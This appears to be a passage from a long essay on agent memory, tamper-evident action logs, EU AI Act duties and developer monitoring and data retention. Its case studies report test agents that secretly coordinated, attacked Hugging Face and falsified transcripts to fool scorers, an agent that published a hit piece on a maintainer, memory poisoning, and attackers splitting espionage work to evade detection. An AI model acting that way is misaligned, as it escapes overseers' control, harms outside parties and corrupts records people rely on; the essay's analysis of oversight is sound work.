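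LangChain's *Your harness, your memory* objects that such summaries take memory away from its owner. Its example is OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has an open-source harness but generates an encrypted summary that can't be used outside OpenAI's systems. LangChain has an interest in this argument because it sells a competing open harness. A user in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, makes a narrower and more convincing complaint, that customers lock themselves in if they rely on the summary and discard the original conversation. A bookkeeper who keeps the full transcript can at least see everything that went into the summary, but can't read the summary itself.

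Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also lets owners write their own summaries, which are readable because the owner's own code produces them. But if the harness keeps recent messages word for word next to such a summary, the reasoning attached to those messages fails a check on some models, and the model has to continue without it. The Agent Client Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them from, has a proposal called *Session compaction* with an optional field for an unencrypted summary that users can read. A developer could comply with the proposal and leave the field empty.

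### Asking an agent what it remembers

If the bookkeeper's agent keeps its memory in a text file, she can open the file and look for Calder Fixings. A subscriber has to rely on the service's memory page or on the agent's answers. Jarin and colleagues compared these two sources in their audit of five commercial services. Each of their invented users had 83 personal details, which came up in ordinary chats without any request to remember them. The auditors then deleted the chat history but left the memory on. They counted the details on the memory page, those the agent gave in reply to a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and those it gave when they asked about each detail in turn.

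| Service | On the memory page | General question | Question about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |

The average gap of about 20% between visible and stored memory is a share of all 83 details, and the relative gap is larger. Users could see about 17 details on average, while specific questions brought out about 35, so the page showed only around half of what the service could use. The general question brought out 19 details on average, only slightly more than the page showed, and it did much worse with Claude.

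Specific questions can also fail. In one session, Copilot denied having the user's birth date when the auditors asked directly, but disclosed it after a more manipulative prompt. A "no" therefore gives a user little evidence that the system doesn't have the information.

Some of the "hidden" details may have come from chat history that the services hadn't fully deleted. When the auditors deleted both history and memory and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers to specific questions, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none. The audit used free accounts and only two invented users, so the exact figures may not hold for others. Whether a detail survives in a hidden memory or a partly deleted transcript makes little difference to the user, because the service can still use information she can't see.

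In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems that developers can build into their own agents. The researchers put the facts into memory themselves, so they had to guess less about what it contained. To test how well an agent describes its memory, they loaded past conversations, asked the agent what it remembered about a topic, and had a second model score the answer. To get a full score, the agent had to report every relevant memory, its source and whether it was still current, without including anything invented or unrelated.

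Their test of correction and deletion used 100 scenarios, each with a chain of related facts. The user changed one fact and asked the agent to forget another. The researchers asked the same questions before and after, and counted a success only if the agent answered correctly both times, so a system got no credit for "forgetting" something it had never learned. After a correction, the agent also had to give only the new answer for any fact that depended on the changed one.

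| Memory system | Score for describing its memory | Deletions that worked (of 100) | Corrections that worked (of 164) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history placed in the prompt | 84.0% | 0 | 1 |
| Mem0 | 80.7% | 0 | 4 |
| Letta | 65.9% | 19 | 6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81.6% | 0 | 6 |
| MilaMem (the researchers' prototype) | 82.6% | 47 | 5 |

Even the agent with the recent history in its prompt scored only 84%. The very poor deletion and correction results need some discounting. The researchers' connection to Mem0 didn't use its function for deleting individual records, and HippoRAG 2 deletes only if it receives the exact text, so these two systems' zeros reflect the set-up more than the products. The correction test is also strict, since an agent fails if it mentions the old value next to the new one. Goel and colleagues ran each configuration once and didn't check the scoring model against human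 judgments. However, MilaMem was built to handle deletion and correction requests and still failed at more than half of the deletions. In Bemula, an earlier benchmark that Goel and colleagues cite, no system fully succeeded on more than 1.5% of requests to forget.

Reading the memory seems clearly better than asking the agent about it, and editing it directly better than telling the agent to change it. Goel and colleagues recommend interfaces for doing both, which supports the earlier proposal that regulators should require inspectable and editable memory. The recommendation is also a reason to prefer the bookkeeper's text file, as long as the file is the only copy. When MilaMem "deletes" a memory, it hides the entry from searches but keeps it in a raw log. An interface that let users edit only the searchable part would give them the same false impression as an incomplete settings page.

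Filtering information before it reaches the memory may work better than removing it later. Goel and colleagues gave MilaMem rules, such as not to retain health information, and had a model screen each entry before storage. With the filter, searches of the memory returned at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts. The filter also dropped about one in six of the facts it should have kept, and losing a supplier's address could cause a bookkeeper as much trouble as storing an unnecessary note.

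### Who could have changed the log

Suppose the bookkeeper's action log shows that the agent paid Calder Fixings without asking. Mr Harlow may suspect that she approved the payment herself and removed the approval from the log. The log is on her laptop and she could have changed it in a minute, so it is poor evidence in her favour.

The agent may also be able to change the log. If it can edit files and has access to the folder where the log is stored, it could overwrite an entry by accident or while "tidying up". The basic precaution is for the harness to write the log automatically, somewhere the agent has no permission to write. The owner could still change the log, because the owner controls the harness.

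A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them. The usual method uses a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint from any text. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and nobody can practically construct a different text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous entry's fingerprint.

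A much simplified rule lets readers check the chain with a calculator. The rule adds the payment in pence to the previous fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last four digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so it starts from zero.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northgate Timber, £412.50 | (0 + 41,250) × 37 = 1,526,250 | 6250 |
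| 2 | Calder Fixings, £618.40 | (6,250 + 61,840) × 37 = 2,519,330 | 9330 |
| 3 | Pennine Couriers, £95.27 | (9,330 + 9,527) × 37 = 697,709 | 7709 |

Now somebody changes entry two to £481.60, which is below the limit. Recalculating its fingerprint gives 3170, but the log still has 9330. If the forger replaces 9330 with 3170, the third entry fails, because its fingerprint should now be 9789 and the log has 7709. In a longer log, the forger would have to recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry as well.

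Someone who can write to the whole file can recalculate and replace all the later fingerprints, and a computer does this in a moment even for thousands of entries. The forged log would run 6250, 3170, 9789 and would be consistent, so nothing in the file itself would reveal the change.

Somebody else has to hold a copy of the last fingerprint. If the bookkeeper had emailed "7709" to Mr Harlow that evening, he could compare it with the 9789 at the end of the forged log and see that something had changed. He couldn't work out from the number which entry she altered or what the original amount was. But if she had sent one every evening, he could narrow the change to a single day and ask the bank for that day's payments.

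The simplified rule is far too weak for real use. Adding £100 to a payment leaves its fingerprint unchanged, because 10,000 × 37 ends in four zeros. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, to rule out tricks like this. Real systems apply these functions to every character of the entry, including the time and the payee. They can also add a random number to each entry, so that the recipient can't work out a payment by trying likely amounts.

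So neither Mr Harlow nor the developer needs to hold the log or even be able to read it. An auditor, insurer or client can keep the fingerprint, preferably one who would not help the owner cover up a mistake. The need for integrity is a good reason to involve a second party, but not to take the log out of the owner's custody.

Anthropic already runs a similar check on its newest models. It verifies that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. Changing one early message makes every later block fail, much as changing entry two breaks entry three. The check is meant to stop people from editing a conversation until the model prints its hidden reasoning, not to help auditors. The owner can drop the failed blocks and carry on, and the check doesn't cover log files that are never sent back to Anthropic.

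### Entries that were false from the start

A hash chain preserves a false entry just as it does a true one. It also can't reveal a payment that the harness never logged, or changes that the owner made before sending the day's fingerprint. The bank's record matters here because it comes from a party that had no part in writing the log, and the bookkeeper can compare the two line by line.

Memory has no equivalent of the bank statement, and more people can influence what goes into it. In their audit, Jarin and colleagues also pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", as a forwarded email might, and then asked for help with an ordinary task. The share of the 83 details that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's share rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. The scenario involved no malicious intent, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness.

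An attacker can plant false or harmful entries in memory, which may influence the agent long after the original message has gone. Goel and colleagues put 360 such entries directly into MilaMem's memory, and the agent's answers followed the planted entry in 216 cases. When a model screened entries both before storage and before use, the number fell to 41. The test skipped the step in which an attacker gets the entry into memory, so it doesn't measure how often a full attack would succeed. The results suggest that owners shouldn't assume a memory is true just because nobody has altered it since the agent stored it.

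To judge an entry, the owner needs to know where it came from. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's memory can have several writers, including the agent, its user, other agents and an organisation that publishes rules. A database can store all their entries without indicating which should take priority. The paper proposes that each entry should be traceable to the session, person, agent, model or policy that produced it. If the note about Calder Fixings cited the email it came from, the bookkeeper could read that email and look for other notes from the same sender.

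Letting people correct a memory is in some tension with keeping a log that nobody can quietly change. Treating the two records differently mostly resolves this. If the note about Mr Harlow's cash flow is wrong, the bookkeeper should be able to change it, since the agent will otherwise go on using it. The action log should keep its mistakes, with any correction added as a new entry. The harness can also log each change to the memory, including who made it and when, so that an auditor can work out what the memory contained on the day of a disputed payment. This log could preserve text that somebody has a right to have erased, although storing only a fingerprint of the old version may be enough to avoid that.

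### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for recruitment or assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, but only to the extent that the logs are under their control.

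None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Some systems already on the market also get a grace period. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the changes mainly affect deadlines and supervisory powers and leave the Act's basic approach intact.

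The Act partly addresses readability. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 21 lets a national authority request access to logs the provider controls. But Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, and it isn't obvious that a model's reasoning counts as an "event". A deployer might be able to comply by keeping a list of actions and a folder of encrypted blocks.

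The phrase about control makes the duty to keep records depend on who has them. Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with an agent it bought from a software firm, and the agent calls a model hosted by a third company. The bank is the deployer, the software firm is the provider, and the third company is the model's developer. The developer has only supplied a general-purpose model, so Articles 19 and 26(6) don't appear to require it to keep its copy of the traffic or its safety record. The bank has no duty to keep those records either, because it doesn't control them. They would be available to an investigator only if the developer's own retention period hadn't run out.

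The bookkeeper's agent is probably outside these rules because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The rules could apply if she set it up to assess her clients' creditworthiness, and she might then become the provider as well as the deployer and have both duties. Paul, Weiss reported that the European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July 2026. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, even if the agent records everyone in the house.

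The Act applies to companies outside the EU when they place systems on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. It does much less for the people the logs describe. Someone significantly affected by a decision made with a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it, but Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) give that person no right to see the log. Mr Harlow, whose money went to Calder Fixings through an agent that isn't high-risk, can't use the Act to get an explanation or the log.

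## What developers can detect with logs, and what they miss without them

Misuse can go unnoticed even in a complete, readable and unaltered log, because each entry may look normal on its own. The bookkeeper's agent looks up suppliers' bank details as part of its job. If somebody used her account to look up four hundred firms she had never dealt with, each lookup would seem just as ordinary, and a person or program could detect the unusual pattern only by examining the lookups together.

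Anthropic gives this as its reason for the 30-day retention rule on its most capable models. Its examples include people who send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and espionage or extortion campaigns that run over many sessions.

### Adding up weak evidence

Weak signs add up according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds that a suspicion is true after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it's false.

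The figures here are illustrative. Say that about one account in 10,000 is misusing a model, and that a certain kind of request is 1.5 times likelier to come from such an account than from an honest one. If each request counts as independent evidence, then after n of them from one account:

```
odds = (1 / 10,000) × 1.5^n
probability = odds / (1 + odds)
```

| Linked requests | 1.5^n | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
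|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.0058 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 19.2 | 95% |

One request provides almost no evidence of misuse, and after ten the account is still very probably innocent. After thirty, the developer can be fairly confident that the account is not innocent, even though the thirtieth request was no more suspicious than the first.

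If the account sends one such request a day, a developer that keeps 30 days of traffic can reach 95%. A developer that keeps ten days never has more than ten requests to combine, so it stays at 0.6% even if the misuse continues for a year. With no retention, it never gets past 0.015%. Splitting the work between accounts has a similar effect. Thirty requests spread evenly over three accounts leave each account at 0.6% unless the developer can tell that the same person is behind all three, and longer retention does not help the developer link them.

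Real requests are not independent, since requests from the same job tend to resemble each other. If every three counted as one piece of evidence, thirty requests would count as ten, and the probability would fall back to 0.6%. A professional security tester might also send all thirty for honest reasons.

The formula might also work without stored text. A developer could keep one running score per account, update it with each request and delete the text immediately. But the score would reflect only what the classifier was looking for at the time. If analysts later discovered a new kind of fraud, they could not search old requests for it, and a reviewer checking a flag could not read the requests behind it. These two uses are a stronger reason to store the text than the formula is.

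It's less clear why the window should be 30 days. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as saying that anomalous activity is easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour", which suggests a window shorter than a month. Slow campaigns and the time investigators need are better arguments for the longer period.

### When the owner is the wrongdoer

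Logs can help catch an owner who misuses an agent, an intruder who uses the owner's credentials, or an agent that does something nobody asked for. The best party to hold the log differs in each case. An owner who means harm is unlikely to report it, so a log on the owner's disk doesn't help anyone else, even if it is tamper-evident.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group succeeded in a handful of cases. Its operators posed as employees of security firms and divided the work into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, then spent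 ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them.

The attackers kept excellent records themselves so that one operator could take over from another. Each target could have seen at most the part of the campaign aimed at its own systems. Anthropic could connect the parts, but only where the group had used Claude.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar operation against roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies. The operators, two of whom were undergraduates, saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, which let them resume each campaign where they had left off. This was ordinary agent memory, and it belonged to the wrongdoers, so giving its owners sole control of every copy would have protected the operation.

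*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses this case to explain why screening requests one at a time isn't enough. The case supports that point but shows little about how much data retention a developer needs, because the operators used models outside the 30-day rule and Anthropic caught them without it. Neither case shows what Anthropic would have found with ten days of data, or with none.

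### When an intruder uses the owner's account

A thief who copies the bookkeeper's API key, the secret code her harness uses to call the model, can send requests from another machine straight to the developer's servers. The developer has a record of every request under the bookkeeper's name, but her own action log has none of them.

Anthropic says stolen keys appeal to attackers because they provide this "cover", can be resold, and let them run attacks at someone else's expense. In one of its cases, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a lone activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and blended the requests with the owners' traffic. Anthropic argues such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring, and it's hard to see how the owner could detect it from a log that doesn't record the intruder's requests.

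The developer may not be able to detect the theft alone either, because it doesn't know which requests are the bookkeeper's. If it gave her a list of the time and size of every request on her account, she could check the list against her own log and pick out the requests she hadn't made, without anyone reading her clients' mail. She might also notice a higher bill. But somebody would need the text of the requests to learn what the thief had done with her account.

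Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that only the customer's staff read the flags under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This works when someone steals a customer's key, because the customer wants the thief caught. If the customer is the wrongdoer, the flags go only to people who will ignore them.

### When the agent itself misbehaves

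An honest owner wants to know when her agent oversteps, and she knows better than anyone what she asked it to do. Her own log is therefore a good place to look, provided that the agent can't alter it. But she can't see whether other people's agents do the same. She might think the £618.40 payment to Calder Fixings was a one-off mistake. If hundreds of other owners' agents had also broken their spending limits that week, a fault in the model would be the likelier explanation. Only a company with many customers' records could detect that pattern.

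Even a company that has all the records may not notice what its agents are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and it was the developer, host, deployer and owner. The test designers estimated that about 30 to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages and looked for ways to cheat. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. The date comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

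| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared software store | An internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | The software store failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff closed the known routes, then resumed testing |
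| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A different alert led staff back to the test | OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were responsible. Comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's revealed the connection. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI's server name had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.

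OpenAI had the logs, and an alert came two weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the safeguards on its public products, which it had switched off for these tests, would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

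Retention did matter afterwards, because OpenAI's account goes back to 8 May, over ten weeks before the company made the connection. Under a 30-day limit, OpenAI would by then have lost the records from before 20 June, including the first messages between agents.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining some of these records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. The entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

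The raw reasoning was essential for understanding motives. It showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. If a developer returns reasoning only in encrypted form, an owner couldn't investigate her own agent's motives this way, even with access to every file on her disk.

METR's records had gaps, although OpenAI had run both the agents and the computers. The transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, partly because some of the agents' computing environments had reset and wiped recent entries. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record to show a different action from the one they had taken. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated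 aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But METR couldn't rule out subtler falsifications, and the model behind about 95% of the agents was no longer available for questioning.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so the investigators had other AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and one failed to make clear that an agent's plainly deceptive act was deceptive. An owner can read a few days of logs herself, but an owner with a thousand agents will face the same difficulty as METR.

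OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, which focused on 7 to 13 July and left out both the events of May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations of raw reasoning. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that a report on these terms isn't independent. Their complaint about scope is fair, but METR states these limits openly, reports that no other important information was removed without a note, and got fuller data when it pointed out what was missing. Still, OpenAI decided what outsiders could see of its own model's misbehavior, which is a reason not to make the developer the sole holder of such records.

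Another commenter worried that misaligned coordination won't be obvious from any individual transcript. To detect it, the person reading the alerts would have to link activity across agents as well as across requests.

### An agent whose only full record was with its operator

In February 2026, an agent running on the OpenClaw harness caused harm in real use rather than in a company's test. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) summarises how the incident began. The agent proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice.

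Shambaugh tried to work out who or what had decided to attack him, but he could reconstruct only the agent's public activity, as he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that ran day and night, which he took as good evidence that it was acting without a person at the keyboard. To tell whether someone had instructed it to retaliate, he needed the history of its instruction file, which either the operator or the agent could have edited, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. He could only ask the unknown operator to come forward with that history.

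The operator came forward anonymously. A later post by Shambaugh, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the operator as denying having told the agent to attack him. The operator usually gave it guidance like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent had switched between models from several providers, so no company could see everything it did, and it kept running for six days after publishing the hit piece. The operator then deleted the machine and server it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The deletion removed the best means of checking the operator's story.

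This case clearly shows the harm of leaving the log with the owner alone, but it's weaker evidence for monitoring by developers. Their systems look for cyberattacks, weapons and fraud, and might well not have flagged an insulting blog post even if one company had handled all the traffic. Shambaugh asks for rules that identify agents and make their operators liable. A rule requiring the operator to keep the log and produce it when someone complains would have helped him more.

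### What the developer of an open-weight model can learn

Shambaugh also points out that the big labs' safeguards don't help with open models on personal computers. When an owner runs an open-weight model on her own machine, no prompts reach its developer, so the developer has no requests to link and no account to ban. The developer can test the model before release, may know how many people have downloaded it, and can read what victims and researchers publish, but it couldn't determine from any of this which copy took a particular action.

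After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the research model responsible and locked away its parameters. The developer of a downloadable model couldn't withdraw it that way. It could release a safer version, but anyone with the old one could keep using it.

Running a model privately limits detection more than releasing its weights does. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which handles the traffic and could look for patterns across requests, as Anthropic does. The developer would learn only what the host chose to share.

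A determined wrongdoer can therefore avoid monitoring by running a model on their own hardware. This weakens the case for monitoring everyone else but doesn't eliminate it. The criminals in Anthropic's September report went to considerable trouble to steal access to hosted models, which suggests that models they could run themselves were not yet a full substitute.

Banks, code-sharing sites and other services that agents act on also keep records, whichever model the agent uses. Hugging Face reported the July break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. When the developer has no logs, an honest owner has nobody else monitoring her agent. If the bookkeeper switched to an open-weight model on her laptop, she would have to watch for intruders and the agent's mistakes herself.

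### How much misuse goes undetected

Published cases show that developers catch some misuse, but not what share of it, because nobody knows how much occurs. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It caught 83% of the accounts misusing Claude in this way if there were 1,000 in total, but only about 8% if there were 10,000. The September 2026 report is even less useful for estimating this share, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and describes them as untypical.

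A developer could do better by estimating the total number of accounts involved in misuse from the overlap between two search methods. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations. In an invented split, the safeguards might have found 600 of them and the investigators 400, with 168 found by both. The safeguards would then have caught 42% of the accounts the investigators found. If they also caught 42% of all accounts involved in misuse, the true total would be about 1,430, and the two methods together would have found 58% of them. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. Since both use the same logs, they probably miss many of the same accounts, so the true rate would be lower than 58%.

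Even a good estimate of the rate wouldn't show how much of it depends on how long logs are kept. To measure that, a developer could rerun its detection systems on its confirmed cases with only ten days of data, or one, and count how many it still found. The result would be far better evidence for a 30-day rule than another account of a successful detection.

### Objections to monitoring by developers

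Many customers see retention as surveillance, because a company that can search their traffic for misuse can also search it for other things. Anthropic replies that it restricts and logs its employees' access and deletes most of the text after 30 days. These measures do limit staff, but the automated systems still have to read everything to work, and customers have to trust the company not to widen what those systems look for. Retention also affects Mr Harlow, whose emails are in the traffic and who had no chance to refuse.

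Stored customer traffic is also a target for theft. OpenAI reports that the July incident didn't affect customer data, but its agents gained administrator control over parts of its research systems, so even a leading developer can lose control of its own computers. Deleting text after 30 days limits what a thief could take. But leaving the only copy with the customer isn't always safer, since the stolen keys in Anthropic's report all came from customers' systems.

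The objection about commercial secrets had the most effect in practice. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules, including the GDPR. This overstates the GDPR, which allows companies to keep data for a justified purpose and a limited time. But many firms also have rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and a promise not to train on the data doesn't satisfy those rules. Anthropic had foreseen the reaction, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes its warning that the data retention rule could "pose real risks to our business success". Because Anthropic accepted that risk, it probably believes its own argument, though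 it may still be wrong about how much data it needs. Within months it was offering business customers an alternative.

A developer can still accuse innocent users even when its statistics are sound. In the illustrative calculation, if it suspended accounts as soon as they reached a 95% probability of guilt, it would be wrong about roughly one in twenty. If it acted at 25%, after twenty requests, three out of four suspended users would be innocent. The bookkeeper could look suspicious just because she took on a client with thirty new suppliers and her agent paid them all in the same month. If the developer suspended her account, her other clients' bills would also go unpaid.

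Human review can clear up such mistakes, and Anthropic's business customers wanted it done by their own staff, who know the work and have permission to see the material. The bookkeeper has no staff, and she can't clear herself if she is the suspect, so someone at the developer has to tell her what triggered the flag and consider her reply. Her action log would then be her best defence, and the developer would have some reason to believe it if she had sent Mr Harlow its fingerprint every evening.

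## Can the owner hold the logs while the developer still checks them?

Most objections to monitoring are about the developer having a copy of the text. The owner could instead keep the only stored copy and let the developer's software read it there. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced systems of this kind in 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule. Both can give the owner custody, but they differ in whom they alert to suspected misuse, which matters most when the owner is the suspect.

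### How the dispute unfolded

Until June 2026, a business with a zero data retention agreement could use Claude models without Anthropic keeping its prompts. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on its own platform and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum and lists the affected models, which have included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since November. Customers who insisted on zero retention had to use other models.

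The rule changed nothing for most people, because Anthropic already kept its consumer subscribers' conversations and kept the bookkeeper's traffic for 30 days. It affected organisations that had negotiated zero retention, many of them in regulated industries. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser to businesses who saw an "almost allergic reaction" among these organisations. That is only one source, but Anthropic also describes specific objections. It reports that a company that lets another firm store its sensitive data has to notify all its customers, update their contracts, and meet its own rules on storage and auditing.

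In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir complained separately that businesses using the leading AI companies' models were giving away their know-how. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that customers pay for intelligence twice, once in money and again in the knowledge they must reveal. Microsoft and Palantir compete with those AI companies for customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic deny training on business data without permission.

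On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company said it designed the system so it could keep offering zero retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, and that Microsoft and Databricks were among those testing the system.

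Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and offered eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models until the new system was ready. Under the new system, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, and the 30-day retention rule remains the default for everyone else, as The Stack points out. CX Today therefore overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement. The public beta opened in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 23 November.

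OpenAI's promise also has conditions. Under its documentation, OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers after notifying them in writing. Under one fallback, Private Retention, OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person may review it unless the law requires that. The other, Safety Retention, applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag and have its staff read it. A customer who chose OpenAI in August to escape Anthropic's rule could still lose zero retention on a future model.

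### What ordinary zero retention leaves behind

Even under zero data retention, the host has to process readable text to run the model, and classifiers still screen each request. The promise to delete the data afterwards has exceptions. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps any image its classifier flags as possible abuse material for a person to review. OpenAI's servers may also keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt for up to 24 hours to save computing time.

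The exceptions are broader for agents, because an agent has to keep its state from one step to the next. OpenAI's interface for hosted agents isn't eligible for zero retention and stores their state until the customer deletes it. Anthropic keeps anything a customer uploads through its Files API until the customer deletes it, regardless of any retention agreement. An owner who wants zero retention generally has to run the harness and store its files herself.

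Microsoft warns customers that zero retention affects only the platform's storage. The customer's application logs, traces and saved chats all remain. This helps an owner who wants to investigate her agent's mistakes, because she still has her own records when the provider keeps no copy. But a client who hears that the firm uses "zero data retention" may wrongly conclude that nobody has kept his letters.

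### A cloud setting that shares data with the developer

Amazon's Bedrock service turned the 30-day rule into a setting. According to AWS's *Data retention*, which describes the settings as they stood in June, a customer can choose between these modes for a whole account or for one project:

- `none`: Amazon stores no text and shares none with the model's developer.
- `default`: the model's own policy applies. Amazon may keep text for safety purposes, but the developer doesn't receive it.
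- `provider_data_share`: Amazon may keep text and share it with the developer, if the model requires this.

Each model has a list of permitted modes, and Fable 5's list contained only `provider_data_share`. A customer on either of the other modes got an error. Choosing to share didn't expose the customer's traffic to every developer. Requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in the same project stayed with Amazon, including any that the customer's software retried there after Fable 5's safety classifier declined them.

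So the owner could still exclude the developer, but only by giving up the model. A company could also lock its organisation to `none` to stop programmers from turning on sharing just to try something new. Amazon decided exceptions with the developer, account by account.

Amazon and Anthropic describe the sharing differently. AWS says Bedrock shares prompts and answers with Anthropic, which keeps them for up to 30 days, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's systems read the text there. But a bank's lawyer would want to know which company's staff could open it, and couldn't tell from these two statements.

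### One request in each design

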